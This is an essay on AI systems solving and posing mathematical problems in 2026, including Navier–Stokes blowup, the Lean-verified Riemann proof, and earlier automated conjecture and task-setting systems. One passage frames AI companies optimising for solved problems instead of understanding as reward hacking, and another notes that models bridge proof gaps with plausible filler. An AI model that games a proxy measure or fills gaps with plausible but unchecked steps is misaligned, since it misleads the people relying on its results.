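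A simpler explanation is that mathematicians neglected trying to disprove these conjectures. When a conjecture has a famous author and most experts believe it, they usually try to prove it. False conjectures then stay open, and an AI system that is equally willing to try both directions will have many of its early successes disproving them. This would explain the pattern even if models have no special talent for it. The explanation is hard to test because nobody records how much time mathematicians spend trying to disprove conjectures.

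Gowers also argued that if models were better than all humans at every part of mathematics, their speed should be producing a flood of results, and in August it wasn't. He expected his analysis to become outdated, perhaps within a month. The October release looks much more like a flood, with 377 results, most of them from a single prompt each. In November a proof settled the most famous open problem in mathematics.

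### The Navier–Stokes equations

Between those two dates, AI systems helped settle a question about fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution in which an outside force pushes the fluid until it blows up. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released related results, also produced with substantial AI input, at almost the same time and earlier than they had planned. Tao (2026) explained that their work extended an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow and lets the slower motion amplify them. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and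 Duede (2026) quote Buckmaster calling the episode "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" and report that a dispute over credit followed the two releases.

OpenAI supplied a written proof and a Lean proof, and in October three researchers reported that the two don't correspond. A proof checker can certify the Lean proof, but that doesn't show whether the written proof is correct.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster went further and proved, with heavy use of AI and a Lean formalisation, that blowup can happen without an outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that experts had thought the strategy might work. A computer finds an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Alpöge and Buckmaster's paper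 still needed work before it was a properly written proof. The result got little attention because Alpöge had announced a bigger one the same day.

### What the Riemann hypothesis asks

There are 78,498 primes below one million. A standard formula estimates 78,628, about 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the range. For a range of one million, the square root is 1,000. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which is defined for complex numbers and encodes the distribution of the primes. He conjectured that all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part exactly 1/2, so on a graph they would lie on one vertical line.

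Models had tried the problem before. In August Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model failed to prove it but raised the proven share of zeros that lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. This was a large improvement on decades of human work, but it didn't obviously bring a full proof closer. Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October, five weeks before the proof, Tao said on a podcast that AI still couldn't touch the problem and guessed that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

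### How the proof works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide from November 2026, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well. The guide begins with the hard estimate, but the logic is easier to follow in the opposite order.

If there were a zero to the right of the line, with real part 0.6, a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x would have to keep swinging up to around x^0.6. A proof that the sum stays below about x^0.51 over long enough stretches would therefore rule out that zero. Proving bounds closer and closer to x^0.5 would rule out every zero to the right of the line. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry that pairs each zero on the right with one on the left, so there would be none on the left either.

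Proving the ceiling is the hard part. Alpöge describes the method as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s on a simpler, related problem. Stepanov's method relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting each root as many times as it repeats. If you can build a polynomial of degree 1,000 with a tenfold root at every point you want to count, there are at most 100 such points. But the method uses derivatives to check for repeated roots, and whole numbers have no obvious derivatives.

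The new proof uses theta lifts as a substitute. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries, and in this argument each lift has roughly the same effect as repeating a root one more time. To handle a sum up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or a thousand when X is one million. Alpöge expected this detail alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The estimate also needs other advanced tools from modern number theory.

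### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released only the Lean code, because a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages and he didn't want to publish something nobody could read. The code is about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

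Volunteers checked it in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things they confirmed.

1. The formal statement says what it should. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already had a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's.
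4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including ones by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

This check is far stronger than a referee's reading of a paper, as another case from the same day suggests. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another expert had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, several people used AI models to find problems in it within about eight hours.

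The checkers probably also made the proof possible. In July the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, told Fortune (2026) that AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. If 1% of a model's steps are wrong, an argument of 300 steps is completely right only about 5% of the time. A proof checker catches each faulty step as it appears, so the model can use brute force, in the broad sense, on the proof piece by piece, retrying only the step that failed.

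Code length is a poor measure of a proof's difficulty. In September Claude took 11 days to write a Lean version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Money Today (2026) reports that Wiles's 129 pages became 13 million lines. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a more readable edition.

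People can check the proof much better than they can understand it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound. By the start of December, the number theorist Jack Thorne was explaining the proof to an overflowing lecture theatre in Cambridge (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

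De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such a result isn't a proof, because a proof should give people insight that they can share. This is partly an argument about a word, and the theorem is true either way. But they are right that the checker measured only correctness, which is one of several things mathematicians want. The lectures and guides suggest that mathematicians intend to keep working, though they could stop now if they only wanted to know whether the theorem was true.

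### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Most of OpenAI's October results needed a single prompt. The Riemann proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work, according to Konstantin Kakaes's Quanta report, which Torres summarises. The timeline in Alpöge's statement starts on 6 October, and he had the complete argument by the Sunday before the announcement, so the last stage took about six weeks.

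Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since his student days and had tried to learn every tool that might help. By his account, he started from a simplified version of the problem that combined two quite different ideas, then worked out which setting in real number theory corresponded to it. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He says he has little mastery of the advanced theory behind the later stages, and that he is paraphrasing Claude's summary for parts of the argument.

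So the human contribution came mostly at the beginning. Alpöge chose the problem and the analogy to pursue, and he could tell which early results were promising. Claude supplied technical knowledge that he lacked, proposed at least one of the central ideas and did nearly all of the formal work. The main evidence for this division is Alpöge's own statement, which he wrote in a hurry. Nobody has tested whether someone without his training could have got the same result. The August attempt, which had a much less specific instruction, failed, but it also used an earlier model.

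### A bridge between fields or a new theory

Sanderson had argued in June that a proof built on a new body of theory would be better evidence about AI's abilities outside mathematics than one that connected existing fields.

In March, Tao said that the problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Going by most early accounts, the second seems closer to what happened. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, a huge project to connect number theory with the study of symmetric functions. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

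Zador, a scientist who says he is not a mathematician, tried to measure this by sorting the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. The evidence is rough because a program assigned the fields based on the names of files and results, but it agrees with what the number theorists said after looking at the argument itself.

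Zador also compares the proof to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more positions than a person could. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means finding a path through a vast tree of possible arguments. The comparison seems right only in the broad sense of brute force. With only ten choices at each step, there would be 10^100 arguments of 100 steps, and Claude can't have examined more than a tiny fraction of them. It must have been very good at choosing which branches to try, presumably because of its training on the mathematical literature.

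The case for new theory rests on the chain of theta lifts. Theta lifts are old, but using √X of them to replace repeated roots seems to be new, and Alpöge calls one of the ideas he started from "new and shocking". New theories also usually begin with a technique that solves other people's problems, and this method proves the same statement for a family of related functions. Alpöge expects it to extend further.

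On balance it looks like a bridge with an important new technique in the middle. Nothing in the accounts so far resembles Galois's groups, a new kind of object that let mathematicians ask questions they couldn't state before. This assessment could change, because the hardest estimate still has no proof that people can read from start to finish, and mathematicians needed about a century to settle what was valuable in group theory.

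If this is right, by Sanderson's reasoning the proof is strong evidence about breadth and much weaker evidence about abilities outside mathematics. It does show a model choosing subproblems very skillfully, since the goal, a 167-year-old question, gave almost no hint of which lemmas would help.

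## Who poses the problems: machines and mathematical conjectures

Mathematicians posed the Riemann, Jacobian and unit distance problems between 80 and 167 years before AI systems settled them. Famous problems tend to be old, so these cases are weak evidence about whether models also pose problems of their own. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is better evidence because it covers hundreds of problems, many of them much less famous.

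### Where OpenAI's problems came from

*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families of results, though other counts give 377. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt, so the goals were assigned. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the 4,000 as major open problems, which suggests that few, if any, were new questions.

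OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* doesn't explain how the company chose the problems, which makes the success rate hard to interpret. The model got results on about 9% of the 4,000 problems, while an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues. The newer list may have been harder. Leech and colleagues also count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 families, which weakens the suspicion Gowers discussed in August that models are mainly good at finding them.

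Trying a problem is now cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failures cost about as much as successes, OpenAI could have attempted all 4,000 problems for $400,000 to $4 million. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had spent millions on the Navier–Stokes problem alone. At these prices, finding problems worth attempting may become harder than paying for the attempts.

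Some of the results do involve choosing subproblems. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that none exists, but the same question about fractions stayed open until the October release. The model proved that no such procedure exists for fractions either, and its proof relies on two other new results in the release. Leech and colleagues don't report whether the model or OpenAI's staff worked out that those two were needed.

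### The supply of good problems

In September, Terence Tao had already worried that good open problems were "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a large AI effort to solve it first. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas secret, which could do lasting damage to a field that has shared them for centuries.

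According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model on 28 August, and by 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The October release came 15 days later.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经), gives the fullest summary of their argument. They see famous problems as landmarks because solving one usually means someone has had a new idea, which other mathematicians then explain and simplify until students can learn it. Solving problems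 is therefore a proxy for understanding, and companies that optimise for the proxy may learn whether many conjectures are true or false without gaining the ideas that used to come with the answers.

This is a complaint about reward hacking, where the faulty checker is the whole field's measure of success. The declaration drew more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but some prominent mathematicians disagreed. Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, explained publicly why he hadn't signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. Mathematicians already accept some human proofs that no single person can fully absorb, and Nguyen expects groups of them to interpret AI proofs likewise.

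An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted proposed a more direct way to conserve problems, asking AI companies to stop testing advanced ones on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI declined, arguing that it needs such tests to develop tools for scientists.

The supply of problems may not run out. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a public list of Erdős's problems, hoped that modern methods would clear away the more obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 entries on the list went from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, or about five or six a month. If AI solves the easier problems faster, the remaining ones may show more clearly what mathematicians don't understand.

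Erdős sometimes wrote ambiguously, so Bloom also had to work out the most sensible version of some problems. The October release raised a similar issue. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days later Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Solved problems can create new ones too. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Grant Sanderson mentions the phrase "unsolved expository problem", coined by the mathematician Timothy Chow for a theorem that people have proved but can't yet explain well. AI could produce many of these problems, and the 17-million-line Riemann proof is an obvious candidate, but explanations are much harder to score than proofs.

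### True, new and worthless

Anyone can produce an unlimited number of conjectures. For example, n² + n + 1,000,002 is even for every whole number n. This is true because n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. It is probably also new, since nobody would have had a reason to write it down.

That conjecture is easy to reject because its proof takes one line. But a conjecture can be hard to prove and still be uninteresting. For example, the claim that π has a 7 in decimal position 10^30 is precise, probably new, and far beyond what any computer can check today, but hardly anyone would care whether it is true. A program can test whether a conjecture is well formed, search the literature for it, look for counterexamples, and measure how long a theorem prover takes to prove it. The claim about π would do very well on most of these tests.

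Mathematicians value a conjecture for what it leads to, and that can take a long time to find out. Sanderson and Patel's example is group theory, which grew out of attempts to solve equations of degree five.

In about 1770, Lagrange was studying why equations of degree four have a general formula. If you rearrange the four variables in ab + cd in all 24 possible ways, you get only three different values:

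ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc.

Lagrange saw that expressions like this one let you reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. To do the same for degree five, he would have needed an expression in five variables that takes only three or four values under all 120 rearrangements, but no such expression exists. Lagrange had found a good way to study the equation, though he didn't prove that it was unsolvable.

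In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that equations of degree five have no general formula. A few years later Évariste Galois developed a way to tell which particular equations can be solved using roots. A checker that rewarded solved problems would have rewarded Abel fully and Galois very little, since Abel had already settled the famous question. Sanderson says it is hard even to describe the problem Galois solved, because Galois didn't use his method to give a specific example of an unsolvable equation.

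The human judges of the time were no better at recognizing the value of groups. They rejected Galois's papers, and he died in 1832 at the age of 20. Joseph Liouville published the work in 1846, and Camille Jordan's full treatment of groups appeared in 1870, a century after Lagrange's work. Some of the best evidence of their value came in the 1960s, when the physicist Murray Gell-Mann used groups to predict quarks.

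Sanderson suggests getting a faster signal by rewarding a model for how small the concepts in its solution are, as well as for solving the problem. The idea has some merit, since a good concept often shortens a long argument. But on the one question Abel and Galois shared, Abel's direct argument might well have scored higher. Groups save effort mostly on other problems, so the score would have to include those, and many of them didn't exist in 1832.

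### Ken Ono on asking good questions

In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, the number theorist Ken Ono argued that mathematicians would never be obsolete because AI "doesn't know how to generate good questions". He gave the interview well before the results of 2026, at a meeting to write the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

Ono says good questions usually come from humility. A mathematician starts with a problem that is too hard and asks a smaller question that might shed light on it, and may ask 30 such questions over 20 or 30 years. Researchers also make guesses they can't justify, which Ono compares to a chatbot's hallucinations. Perhaps nine in ten of these guesses are dumb questions, and researchers learn from them not to go that way again. They keep the occasional guess that they can't rule out. Ono thought AI was weaker than researchers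 at telling the dumb questions from the guesses worth keeping.

Models have since become very good at one part of this, choosing smaller questions that help answer a larger one. Claude must have done that many times in the Riemann proof. Before these results, Daniel Litt, another mathematician, told Epoch AI that models had made it easy to find a lemma in a paper but not to have a good idea. His claim about good ideas is now harder to defend when the ideas are about how to reach an assigned goal. The new proofs are much less relevant to Ono's stronger point, which is about questions that "drive a theory".

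Ono's own work also includes a question that a computer helped suggest. He and two colleagues found formulas that detect prime numbers using partitions, which are ways of writing a number as a sum. He says the first hints came from patterns that computers had found.

One of these formulas is simple enough to check by hand. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n. Then take every way of writing n as a sum that uses exactly two different sizes of part, multiply the number of times each size appears, and add up the products to get M(n). For n ≥ 2, the equation

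(n − 1)(n − 2) σ(n) = 8 M(n)

holds exactly when n is prime. For n = 5, the sums are 1+1+1+2, 1+2+2, 1+1+3, 1+4 and 2+3, and their products are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. So M(5) = 9, and both sides equal 72. For n = 4, the sums are 1+1+2 and 1+3, which gives M(4) = 3. The left side is 42 and the right side is 24, so 4 isn't prime.

A computer can find that such a pattern holds for the first thousand numbers without showing why it matters, which Ono already knew. Logicians had shown in the 1970s that some polynomial must produce exactly the primes, but the known examples were unwieldy, with over 20 variables. The new formulas were a much more usable way to pick out the primes.

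### Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine

Programs have been making conjectures since at least the 1970s. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote Graffiti, which proposed inequalities about networks of nodes and links. It kept a collection of example networks and calculated quantities for each, such as the independence number, which is the size of the largest set of nodes with no links between them.

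Testing inequalities against the examples alone would have let through many weak ones, so Fajtlowicz added a second filter. Graffiti kept a new inequality only if it was true for every stored network and gave a tighter limit than all earlier conjectures on at least one. Suppose the existing conjectures limit some quantity to at most 5, 7 and 9 on three networks. Graffiti would keep a new one that gives 6, 6 and 10, because its limit is tighter on the second network, but would reject one that gives 6, 8 and 10. This filter tests automatically whether a conjecture adds anything, with little computation and no proof.

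Fajtlowicz circulated Graffiti's conjectures in a long list called *Written on the Wall*, and well-known mathematicians, including Erdős, took an interest. In 1988 Fan Chung proved one of the best-known conjectures, that the average distance between two nodes in any connected network is at most the network's independence number. Many others turned out to be false. In 2024 Milo Roucairol and Tristan Cazenave tested search programs on 13 Graffiti conjectures that had already been refuted. The programs refuted 12 of them within seconds, and also refuted one that was still open. So Graffiti could propose statements worth an expert's time, but people chose the quantities it worked with, and its list needed a lot of sorting.

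The Ramanujan Machine, which researchers at the Technion in Israel described in *Nature* in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as π and e. One of its conjectures was

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …)))).

If you stop after one, two, three and four fractions, you get 2.75, 2.7222, 2.71875 and 2.71833, which quickly approach e = 2.71828….

One of its algorithms calculates many simple expressions that contain the constant, separately calculates many continued fractions like the one above, and looks for matching values. With a million of each, it compares a trillion pairs after only two million calculations. About 100 of those pairs would match to ten decimal places by chance, so the algorithm recalculates the matches to many more places, and a coincidence is very unlikely to survive. This check is excellent at identifying conjectures that are probably true, and the search is close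 to brute force in the narrow sense.

It was less clear whether the formulas mattered. The number theorist Frank Calegari complained in 2019 that the early ones followed easily from classical results. The team acknowledged in *Nature* that several of its conjectures had been simple to prove in retrospect, while others were still unproved.

The formulas became more useful as their number grew. After a much larger search, the researchers noticed that many formulas fitted into a common structure, which they named a conservative matrix field. In *From Euler to AI* (2025), they used language models to collect formulas for π from some 455,000 papers. They confirmed 385 different formulas and proved relations between 360 of them, and 166 of the formulas came from a single conservative matrix field. Brute force had no measure of importance and produced many minor conjectures, but people found a concept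 in them, which is a fairly good outcome for such a method.

### Newer generators

Recent systems produce conjectures in far larger numbers. LeanConjecturer, from 2025, uses a language model to write new statements in Lean based on files in Mathlib. It made 12,289 conjectures from 40 files. Of these, 3,776, or about 31%, were valid Lean and too hard for a standard automatic proof tool. The developers wanted exercises for training theorem provers, and difficulty is a reasonable measure for that purpose, but it is weak evidence that a mathematician would want to know the answer.

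TongGeometry, which Chinese researchers introduced in 2024, is one of the few systems that experts have judged by the problems they pose. It generated 6.7 billion geometry theorems whose proofs need an extra point or line that isn't in the original figure, a common feature of good competition problems. The team submitted ten problems to mathematical olympiads, which used three. The result is impressive, but ten submissions are a small sample, and competition organisers want something more specific than researchers do, namely an elegant problem that a strong student can solve in an hour or two.

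George Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) tried to build the missing score directly. They created FERMAT, an environment in which a program can define new concepts, make conjectures and prove them. A language model writes and improves small programs that rate how interesting each concept is, much as AlphaEvolve improves its search programs. The best of these rating programs led to more discoveries in elementary number theory than hand-written ones did. But mathematicians had made these discoveries long ago, so they can be checked against textbooks. The method can learn what people have found interesting, but how well that would carry over to concepts nobody has seen is an open question.

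Models could also judge for themselves which problems are interesting. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared language models' ratings of mathematics problems with those of ordinary people and olympiad competitors. Many of the models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting, but they didn't reproduce the spread of human opinion, and most matched people's reasons only weakly. This suggests that models could help filter out dull problems, but it is much weaker evidence about research, where the most valuable idea may be one that most judges reject, as they rejected Galois's.

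### Kepler's search

The difference between posing problems and solving assigned ones may be smaller than it seems. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao*, Tao discusses how Johannes Kepler found the laws of planetary motion. Kepler tested one relation after another against Tycho Brahe's astronomical observations. On this view, proposing ideas is also trial and error, and it only looks different because the ideas take longer to check.

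Kepler's third law seems to support this. The law is that T² = R³, where R is a planet's average distance from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance and T is its orbital period in years.

| Planet | R | T | R³ | T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 140.9 | 140.7 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 868 | 868 |

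Trying every power from 1 to 5 for both a planet's distance from the Sun and its orbital period gives only 25 combinations, and a computer would find the right one instantly. Kepler first looked for a link between distance and period in the 1590s and didn't find this one until 1618.

But the search is that small only once you know to compare R with T and to look for one law that covers every planet. Kepler knew this partly because of Copernicus. In the older Earth-centred astronomy, the observations didn't fix the planets' relative distances, so there were no reliable values of R. Once Copernicus put the Sun in the middle, the distances could be worked out from the observations. Yet a better theory can make worse predictions at first, and the podcast gives Copernicus's circular orbits as an example. A checker that scored theories only on accuracy could have rejected the framework Kepler needed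 to state his law.

Kepler also had strong beliefs about what a good answer would look like. He thought the Sun physically drove the planets, which gave him a reason to connect their speeds with their distances from it. He also thought God had arranged the heavens by geometry and musical harmony. This belief kept him looking for simple ratios but also misled him. In 1596 he proposed that the gaps between the six known planets matched the five regular solids, such as the cube, nested inside one another. There are 120 ways to order five solids, so it isn't surprising that one of them roughly fitted the five gaps.

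Brahe's data were a good checker for some of Kepler's other ideas. Kepler's best circular model of Mars's orbit was off by as much as 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He trusted Brahe's measurements to be more accurate than that, so he abandoned the model and eventually arrived at an ellipse.

Kepler could use the data to check whether a relation fitted, but not whether it was important. He never gave up the solids, and in 1621, three years after he found the third law, he published a new edition of his book about them. Newton showed how important the third law was in 1687, when he connected it with a force of gravity that weakens with the square of the distance.

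The trial-and-error account is right about a good deal of Kepler's work, and nothing in the story requires an ability that a machine couldn't have. Training also gives a language model priors about which relations are worth trying, and some of them are probably better than Kepler's. Slow checking is the larger obstacle. A fast checker can test a thousand proposals in parallel, but if each proposal needs decades of later work to prove its worth, generating more of them doesn't produce the first verdict any sooner.

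AI might shorten that wait, at least in mathematics. A concept is valuable when it helps people solve other problems, and models can now attempt thousands of those in weeks. Someone could run the same model on a large set of open problems with and without a new definition, then compare the results. This would apply Cao and Yang's test of a concept, with the 4,000 problems in place of the 20 programs. The test would favour concepts that help with questions people are already asking, so in 1832 it would have missed much of the value of groups, because nobody was yet asking about quarks.

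## Systems built to set their own tasks

Long before the mathematics results of 2026, researchers were building programs that set their own tasks, mostly in much simpler settings such as mazes, obstacle courses and short pieces of code. Such a program needs a way to generate new tasks and a way to select which ones to keep. Generating tasks is usually the easy part, as it is with conjectures. The systems differ mainly in how they select tasks and in how much of that selection people specified in advance.

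### Novelty search

The maze robot in Lehman and Stanley's book comes from a real experiment. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce small neural networks that steer a simulated robot. The algorithm tests a population of networks, breeds from the highest scorers with random changes, and repeats. In the ordinary version, a network scores more the closer its robot stops to the exit. Novelty search ignores the exit and works like this:

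1. Run the robot for a fixed time and record where it stops.
2. Find the k nearest places where other robots have stopped, counting both the current population and an archive of past robots.
3. Score the robot by its average distance from those places, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its score is above a threshold, and breed from the highest scorers.

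In the maze, "dist" was the squared distance. If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3, while one that stops 10, 10 and 20 units away scores 200. Once many robots have stopped in the same dead end, another robot that stops there scores almost nothing.

In the harder of two mazes, the robot had to move well away from the exit before reaching it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness to the exit solved it in 3 and choosing parents at random solved it in 4. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports later tests with even more deceptive mazes. In the worst of these, the objective-driven search had no successes in 100 runs, novelty search had 48, and a variant that rewards unexpected behaviour had 67.

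But novelty search's success depended partly on the maze. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the objective-driven search, because a robot could now earn a high novelty score by going a little further into the empty space outside. The results also depended on what the algorithm recorded. When it recorded only each robot's final distance from the exit, rather than its final position, novelty search solved the walled maze in 11 of 40 runs. Lehman and Stanley say that people have to fit the measure of novelty to the problem, so people still decide which differences count.

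### POET: making the obstacle courses as well

Novelty search explores a maze that never changes. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) lets the environment change too. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. It starts with one untrained walker on flat ground and then repeats three operations.

- It makes new courses by randomly changing existing ones, for example by widening the gaps. Only courses whose own walkers score at least 200 can have offspring.
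- It trains each walker on its own course.
- It tries walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another one does better there.

POET admits a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which filters out courses that are too hard or too easy. It gives priority to the most novel candidates. In the main experiments, it kept at most 20 courses and removed the oldest to make room for new ones.

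A course counted as solved if the walker reached the end with a score of at least 230. Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on each one from scratch, five times. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling over, so these ones learned to stand still in front of the first serious obstacle. Training on a series of steadily harder courses that led straight to the target often worked when the target was in the easiest group of POET's courses, but it failed on harder targets even with the same amount of training.

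This comparison favours POET, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. Nobody gave POET a target in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching any particular one. The experiment shows that direct training fails to solve many solvable courses, but it gives much less evidence about whether POET would be a good way to solve a course that someone needed solved.

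The evidence for moving walkers between courses is stronger. With these transfers turned off, POET solved none of the most difficult courses. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET moved a copy to a course with small stumps, where it had to learn to stand up and jump. After returning to the flat course, the copy became faster than the original and eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training. Someone trying to improve walking on flat ground would have had no obvious reason to add stumps.

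POET's designers chose the types of obstacle and their maximum sizes, so it could widen a gap but not invent a new type of obstacle, such as a ladder. Its direct successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimisation.

### OMNI: a language model's sense of what is interesting

POET's difficulty filter can't distinguish worthwhile tasks from dull ones. This matters more as the range of possible tasks grows, since a household robot could keep learning slightly different ways to arrange cutlery. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. People often write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on their text may have picked up some of their taste. Earlier researchers tried to write formulas for interestingness, but learning systems tended to satisfy the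 formulas with trivial variations.

The main experiment used Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, with 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the learner always failed. One version of the system chose tasks at random. Another favored tasks on which the learner's success rate was changing, a measure called learning progress. OMNI also used learning progress, but it used GPT-3 to judge which tasks were interesting and made the others a thousand times less likely to be chosen.

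| How the system chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|
| At random | 3 |
| Learning progress | 9 |
| Learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 14 |

GPT-3 did almost as well as a perfect judge would have. But the researchers had already decided which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones in this experiment were simple repeats. Recognising that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting one takes common sense, which is very different from the ability to see promise in an unfamiliar idea.

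In a second experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself, such as slicing a potato, and wrote the code that checked whether the robot had done them. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) took this further by having a model write whole environments as code. In another call, a model then compared each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judged whether it was interestingly different.

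### Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own exercises

More recent systems mostly work with code instead of game worlds. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied RLVR without any human-written questions. A single language model writes coding exercises and then tries to solve them. In each exercise, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python runs each proposed program to check that it works and gives the same result twice, and later checks the model's answers.

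The model also earns a reward for each exercise it proposes. If the solving attempts succeed at an average rate s, the reward is

- 0, if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − s, otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although for any single exercise the formula pays most when exactly one attempt succeeds. Both descriptions make sense once you allow for luck. Suppose the model makes n independent attempts, each with a chance q of success. The expected reward is then

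(1 − q) − (1 − q)ⁿ,

because the reward drops from 1 to 0 whenever every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the expected reward is highest, at about 0.65, when q is about 26%. It is 0.50 when q is 50%, and only 0.07 when q is 1%. With 32 attempts, the best q falls to about 11%, so a larger budget for solving pushes the model toward harder exercises.

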